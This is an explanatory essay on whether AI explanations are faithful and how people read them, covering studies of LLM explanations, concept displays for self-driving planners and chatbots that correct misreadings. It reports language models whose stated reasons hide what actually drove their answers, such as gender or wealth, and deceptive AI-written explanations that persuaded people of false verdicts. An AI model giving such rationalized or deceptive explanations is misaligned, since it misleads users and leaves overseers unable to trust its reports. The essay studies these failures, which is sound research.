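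For each concept, they calculate two numbers. The causal effect is the average shift in the model's answers when the concept changes. If p(y) is the share of answers y to the original question, and q(y) the share after a change, the shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)),

which is zero if the shares stay the same. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. An explanation is faithful to the extent that these two numbers go up and down together across the concepts in a question.

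Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man (candidate A) or a 26-year-old woman (candidate B) was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, it chose B 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' ages, traits and skills but never their gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender had no influence, the model should still have chosen B, now a man, about 74% of the time. Instead, it chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time.

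The effect of this swap is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42, but the explanations imply that gender has no effect. The stated reasons changed to fit the choice. One explanation cited B's problem-solving skills as the reason to prefer her, and after the swap another cited the experience that comes with age as the reason to prefer A.

Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o could choose either man or answer that this was undetermined.

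| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses the other questions. With only three concepts, their estimate is imprecise (90% interval −0.92 to 0.28). But the table shows that every explanation cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected the answer, and none cited their wealth, which affected it a great deal.

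The men's wealth had a hidden influence on GPT-4o's answers, but this was not simple prejudice against the poor. The model almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social status. A user who reads only the explanation would think GPT-4o avoids such judgements whenever the evidence is weak.

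The researchers found similar gaps in medicine. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. The researchers tested models from 2024 or earlier on only 30 questions per subject, so the results show how explanations can mislead, but not how often current models' explanations do.

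### Unfaithful but still useful

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on short descriptions of patients, employees and other people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to a similar case that usually differed in one or two details, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

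gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Gains from the 18 models' explanations ranged from 11% to 37%. No people took part, so Hong and Roth's study, which used volunteers, is still the better guide to what users learn.

The two findings are compatible because Matton and colleagues ask whether the stated reasons are the ones that changed the answer, while Mayne and colleagues ask whether the explanation helps someone predict the next answer. Mayne and colleagues treat this as a sign of faithfulness, but an explanation can help with prediction without describing what happened inside the model.

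Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT, for example) that had given the same answer. These outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, even though the outside model had no access to the first model's computation. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something any capable model can supply, such as a sensible account of how people usually decide such cases. The model's own explanations kept an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

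Suppose a model ranks older job applicants higher, but the explanation given for its rankings is experience. If the older applicant is more experienced in 95 out of 100 pairs, a manager who believes the explanation will predict 95 of the model's choices correctly. The false belief does little harm if the manager only wants to know roughly whom the model will pick from a similar pool of applicants. But it does a lot of harm if the manager wants to find out whether the model discriminates by age, or tries to improve its choices by adding more detail about experience. The manager's predictions will also be wrong more often if many experienced young people apply.

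The average gain can hide such failures. All five predictors made a wrong prediction after seeing between 5% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight and explained that when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

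The same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single reversal like this does not prove a hidden reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of faithfulness need to allow for this randomness. Mayne and colleagues estimated its effect for two models. For one, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of only 78%, because some answers were random. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for some, but not most, of the shortfall.

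### Explanations read from a model's internal activity

Researchers can also try to explain a language model by translating its internal activity into words, without relying on the model's own account. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic has also published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, on turning Claude's internal activity into text.

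In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that tools for doing this are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey says the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A readable description of internal activity can still be wrong, just as a CW-Net label can misname what the planner is responding to, and an ordinary user has no way to check it.

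No published study appears to have tested whether such text gives users a more accurate picture of a model. The closest, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), tested scores instead of text. The researchers asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Their software compared the model's internal activity with directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), much as TCAV does for concepts. Only one of the two groups saw the resulting scores on a chart before chatting with the bot.

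Before seeing the chart, participants guessed how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their guesses differed from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Some of this difference may arise because the guesses were ratings from 0 to 10 while the scores measured network activity, and the two don't share a natural scale. Karny and colleagues did not test whether the chart corrected people's guesses.

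People who saw the chart did not revise their instructions more often than people who didn't, but they trusted the chatbot more. That added trust isn't necessarily good, because the score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, was the least reliable of the eight checked. When the researchers wrote instructions calling for different levels of hallucination, the level explained only 34% of the variation in the score.

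## What happens when the explanation is wrong or is read too broadly?

If a car brakes and its screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle", the driver may trust this concept display more than is justified, like the people who trusted a chatbot more after seeing its chart.

The explanation may be wrong about the system, as it was in the episode that Kenny and colleagues left out of their results, where a faulty trajectory generator had caused the braking.

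The explanation may also accurately describe a mistake inside the system. If the planner responds to a vehicle that isn't there, as it may have done beside the traffic cone, a label naming that vehicle correctly identifies what the planner is responding to, even though it misdescribes the road. Tomov writes that the explanation of the cone episode helped the researchers understand the fault and eventually fix it.

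A driver may also read too much into an accurate explanation. Suppose the planner brakes for a parked van and the screen correctly gives the van as the reason. The driver then concludes that the planner will brake for every stopped vehicle, including a lorry lying on its side, although the explanation covered only that one decision.

If the screen misreports what the planner is doing, the driver should trust the screen less. If the planner itself makes a mistake, the driver should take over sooner. If the label is accurate but the driver has read too much into it, the driver should expect less of the label. The words on the screen are the same in all three cases, so the driver has to find out some other way which problem has occurred.

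### Can people tell a generalisation from a mistake?

An explanation can be imprecise without being wrong. If a network's concept of a cyclist also covers people on electric scooters, that is probably a useful generalisation, but if it covers pedestrians pushing prams, it wrongly groups together people who move differently.

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people notice this kind of difference. Thirty-three participants looked at photographs of people near railway tracks, each with an AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They first said whether the verdict was correct. They then saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised in the photograph, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. There was no real AI, and Müller assembled the snippets by hand to control how well they matched the photograph.

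The table describes the five kinds of match, using a photograph of someone walking on the tracks as the example, and gives the average ratings across all the photographs.

| Match | What the five snippets show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
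| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing, with no tracks | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalisation lower than the precise match, and about the same as an AI that consistently recognised the wrong action. Müller had expected them to rate it as highly as the precise match, because an AI that recognises "being on tracks" has detected what makes the scene dangerous. Participants did notice when the snippets got the person's position relative to the tracks wrong.

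Participants may have given equal ratings even though they saw the difference. Standing on railway tracks is about as dangerous as walking on them, so someone could reasonably treat the wrong action as a harmless error. However, fewer than 40% of the labels that participants wrote for these two kinds of snippet mentioned an action, so many participants may not have noticed what the people were doing. When participants commented on how varied the snippets were, it was almost always to criticize them.

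The verdict also affected the ratings more than the explanation did. Participants gave the AI an average of 44.3 when they agreed that a scene was dangerous but its snippets were irrelevant, and 40.7 when its snippets matched precisely, showing that it had recognised the scene, but they disagreed with its "dangerous" verdict. A safety driver who judges the planner by whether the car stops for a cyclist could similarly overrate a planner that stops for the wrong reason.

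Participants might only have needed to be told that some variation is good. Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people an instruction video for *When more precision is worse*, warning that an AI whose concept images are too similar to the photograph may fail to recognise other scenes. This time, the five concept images either kept or varied the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background. Only the background was irrelevant to danger. If it stayed the same in all five images, the AI was apparently relying on it.

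Participants gave higher ratings when the images kept the relevant features. Ratings averaged 60.1 when distance stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. They averaged 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is not a significant difference. Forty of the 59 people rated the two kinds of background within five points of each other, 14 preferred the AI that kept the background, and only five preferred the AI that varied it. The warning therefore led very few people to give an AI a lower rating for relying on something irrelevant.

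They may still have noticed the repeated background and decided that it mattered less than the rest. A single overall rating can't distinguish this from failing to notice it. The problem is harder to spot in CW-Net's display, which shows a label without the scenes behind it, so a driver can't see whether those scenes share an irrelevant street or type of weather. Müller suggests that adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the images could help people recognise a generalisation, but has not tested this.

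### Wrong explanations of good driving

Drivers can check some explanations by looking at the road. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (*What Did My Car Say?*, 2025) studied what people think of a self-driving car that drives well but gives visibly wrong explanations. They showed 232 people, with an average age of 24, simulated videos of a car dealing with situations such as roadworks, erratic drivers and people stepping into the road. A dashboard message, also read aloud, explained each action.

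Each participant saw nine situations in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation is "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The low-error explanation gives the right action but wrongly names a cyclist as the reason. The high-error explanation gives the wrong action as well, merging right because of a cyclist. After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether to rely on it or take control themselves.

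| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were significant. People were less satisfied with wrong explanations. They also had less confidence in the car's driving, although the driving hadn't changed. When the message gave the wrong action, confidence was about 0.45 points lower if that action would have caused an accident than if it would not.

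The loss of confidence, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues, may have been justified. If only the message was wrong, the car had recognised the pedestrian and its driving ability was unaffected. If the message correctly reported what the car had detected, the car had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist and might misjudge how the next pedestrian will move. Participants could not tell which error had occurred, so becoming more cautious was reasonable. Whether such caution makes a real driver safer depends on the error, because if only the message was wrong, caution could lead the driver to take over from a car that was handling the situation well.

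Seeing all three versions of each situation probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on an ordinary journey. The researchers also asked participants what they would do, not what they did, and didn't measure what they believed had caused the car's actions. Still, the results suggest that people penalise explanations that contradict what they can see. They can't see that a label is false when it fits the scene. For example, if the planner brakes behind a parked van because of a map error, "approaching stopped vehicle" will look right.

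### When a false explanation persuades

Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested how people respond to false explanations that they can't check. In their experiments, an AI fact-checker judged news headlines and explained its verdicts. Honest explanations argued for the correct verdict, and deceptive ones argued for the wrong verdict. The researchers used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write both kinds and selected good examples, so the experiments show the effect that fairly convincing explanations can have.

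In the earlier experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), 128 people judged 14 headlines before and after reading an explanation. The table shows how accurate their judgements were, taking into account how sure they were.

| Headlines | Before any explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
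|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

On average across true and false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. Whether participants thought the fact-checker was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

A larger experiment separated the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict by showing some participants only "This is true" or "This is false" and others an explanation as well. The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,192 people, about half of whom judged trivia instead of headlines. The latest version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports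 only the 589 who judged headlines.

Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total shift, and the explanation added the other 30%.

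Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing ratings by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and the rating scale may account for some of the difference. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The safer conclusion is that deceptive explanations can be roughly as persuasive as honest ones.

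Few personal qualities seemed to protect people from deceptive explanations. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected by them, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Illogical explanations, in which the verdict wouldn't follow even if the stated reasons were true, produced less belief in false headlines than logical ones did (by 0.35 points), but the difference for true headlines was not significant.

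Checking the logic would not help a driver much, because "approaching stopped vehicle" is a logical reason to brake even if it was not the planner's reason. The comparison with cars has limits, since these explanations were about whether headlines were true, not how the AI had reached its verdict. But drivers reading about a planner's internal state are in a similar position to the participants, because they can't inspect that state.

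If false explanations persuade people about as well as true ones, success should be measured by how much more often people accept true explanations than false ones, not by the share of people who accept an explanation. Suppose 80 out of 100 labels are true. With display A, drivers accept 80% of the true labels and 75% of the false ones. With display B, they accept 70% of the true labels and 20% of the false ones. Drivers accept more labels overall with A (79, compared with 60 for B), but B does better on the measure that matters, with a gap of 50 percentage points rather than 5.

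| | True labels accepted | False labels accepted | Share of accepted labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 64 | 15 | 19% |
| Display B | 56 | 4 | 7% |

Display A would do better in a survey that only measured agreement, because drivers accept 79 out of 100 labels with it instead of 60. But drivers using display A are poor at rejecting false labels. Of all the labels, 20% are false, and 19% of the ones they accept are false. The question omitted from the CW-Net survey suggests that its participants would have accepted false labels too.

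### Drawing conclusions the explanation can't support

Even a true explanation can leave someone with a false belief. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, published in September, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants studied three kinds of explanation for one applicant's score:

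- Feature importance shows how much each factor, such as the rate of on-time payments, raised or lowered the score.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest set of changes that would have led to a different result.
- An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the applicant's score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the researchers asked participants which factors mattered most, whether a particular factor had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could do to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations contains enough information to answer all four questions. Participants mostly read the displayed information correctly, but when the explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and based their answer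 on that.

For example, all nine participants tried to judge from the ICE curves which factors had mattered most, and one reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important factor. This reasoning can fail. Suppose each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds one point to the score, and feature importance compares the applicant with an average one. Payment rate then has no importance for an applicant whose rate is average, however steep the curve is. The curve shows how the score would change if the factor changed, but the participants wanted to know how much the factor's current value had contributed. Similarly, seven participants assumed that the factors in the smallest set of changes were the most important.

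Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", borrowing a software engineering term for a simplification that people can use safely only if they know what it hides. The term is unrelated to concept leakage or label leakage. The same explanation can be adequate for one question and leaky for another.

Supplying the missing information may not correct a misreading. The researchers showed participants all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and treat the others as confirmation. One participant, who had wrongly used the ICE curves to judge importance, saw that the feature-importance chart matched their judgment and took this as proof that the curves could show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the chart and ignored it.

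A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. After reading the feature-importance explanation, one participant still thought the factors in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information without saying why the counterfactual couldn't provide it. Participants could add the new information to what they knew and keep their mistaken belief, as readers can when a text doesn't refute a misconception.

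### Repairing the misreading

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to correct the mistake as well as answer the question. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide this.
3. If not, it tells the user why not.
4. It presents an explanation that can answer the question and says why that one is suitable.

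A language model interprets the question and writes the reply. When writing, it consults a list the researchers prepared of what each explanation is for, how it works and what it cannot establish. Ordinary programs calculate the explanations, which reduces the risk that the language model will make up the numbers.

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people. Each person studied either feature importance or ICE curves for two applicants. A third saw only the explanation with a short note about it, a third used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and a third used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about explanations for two new applicants. For six questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table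 shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, cannot tell | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, cannot tell | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Stating the limits helped, and offering a suitable alternative helped further. Participants also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. This held for ICE curves too, where the full Navigator raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.4 percentage points. The chatbot was off during the test, so people must have remembered something from using it.

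They may have remembered only a fairly narrow rule. The Navigator could tell someone that an ICE curve does not show importance, and the test then asked about importance for another applicant. Applying that rule to a new case is useful, but it doesn't show that people would recognise the limits of a kind of explanation they had never discussed. The chatbot users also spent about six minutes longer on the study than people who saw only the explanation, so some of their advantage may come from extra time and attention. Time is less of a concern when comparing the two chatbots, because people used them for similar lengths of time.

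The experiment had no group whose chatbot offered another explanation without stating the limits of the original, so the evidence that such a chatbot falls short comes only from the nine interviews. Even after using the full Navigator, people wrongly gave a definite answer to more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

With the Navigator, participants did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand, but they became much better at recognising what they could not learn from them. Clarity ratings alone would not have shown most of this improvement.

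### What a designer can do

A designer could show how uncertain an explanation is, but none of these experiments tested whether doing so helps. A record like "this label matched the road in two out of ten past cases" would be easier to interpret than the percentages on CW-Net's screen. Engineers would still have to investigate a sample of the mismatches before the display could show drivers whether to doubt the label or the planner.

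There is better evidence for stating the scope of an explanation. In the Navigator experiment, doing so raised the share of correct "cannot tell" answers by 18 to 21 percentage points, and by 37 to 44 points when the chatbot also offered a suitable alternative. The warning in Müller and Klausing's instruction video seems to have achieved much less. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but a likely reason is that the Navigator pointed out a limit when someone was about to overstep it, while the video gave general advice in advance. Nobody has tested this approach with drivers, but if a driver asks after a test whether the car will stop for every parked van, a similar system could reply that the label describes one decision, then show how the planner responded to other parked vans.

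Designers can also give people a way to check the explanation, such as removing the traffic cone. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that people penalise false explanations when they can compare them with the road. For explanations that people can't check by looking, Danry and colleagues propose prompts to stop and reflect, alternative explanations shown alongside the main one, and training in logic. They didn't test any of these in their experiment, but they cite earlier work in which an AI that asked questions helped people spot logical flaws better than one that gave explanations.

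For a planner, an engineer could run the check by replaying a drive with a lower score for "approaching stopped vehicle" so the driver can see whether the chosen path changes. This would test whether the score affects the path, but not whether its label is accurate. No experiment has yet tested whether such replays help drivers reject false labels. The replays would also have to happen after the drive. The Rundown notes that no one has yet shown that drivers get the insight from CW-Net early enough to intervene reliably. Checking the label would take even longer.
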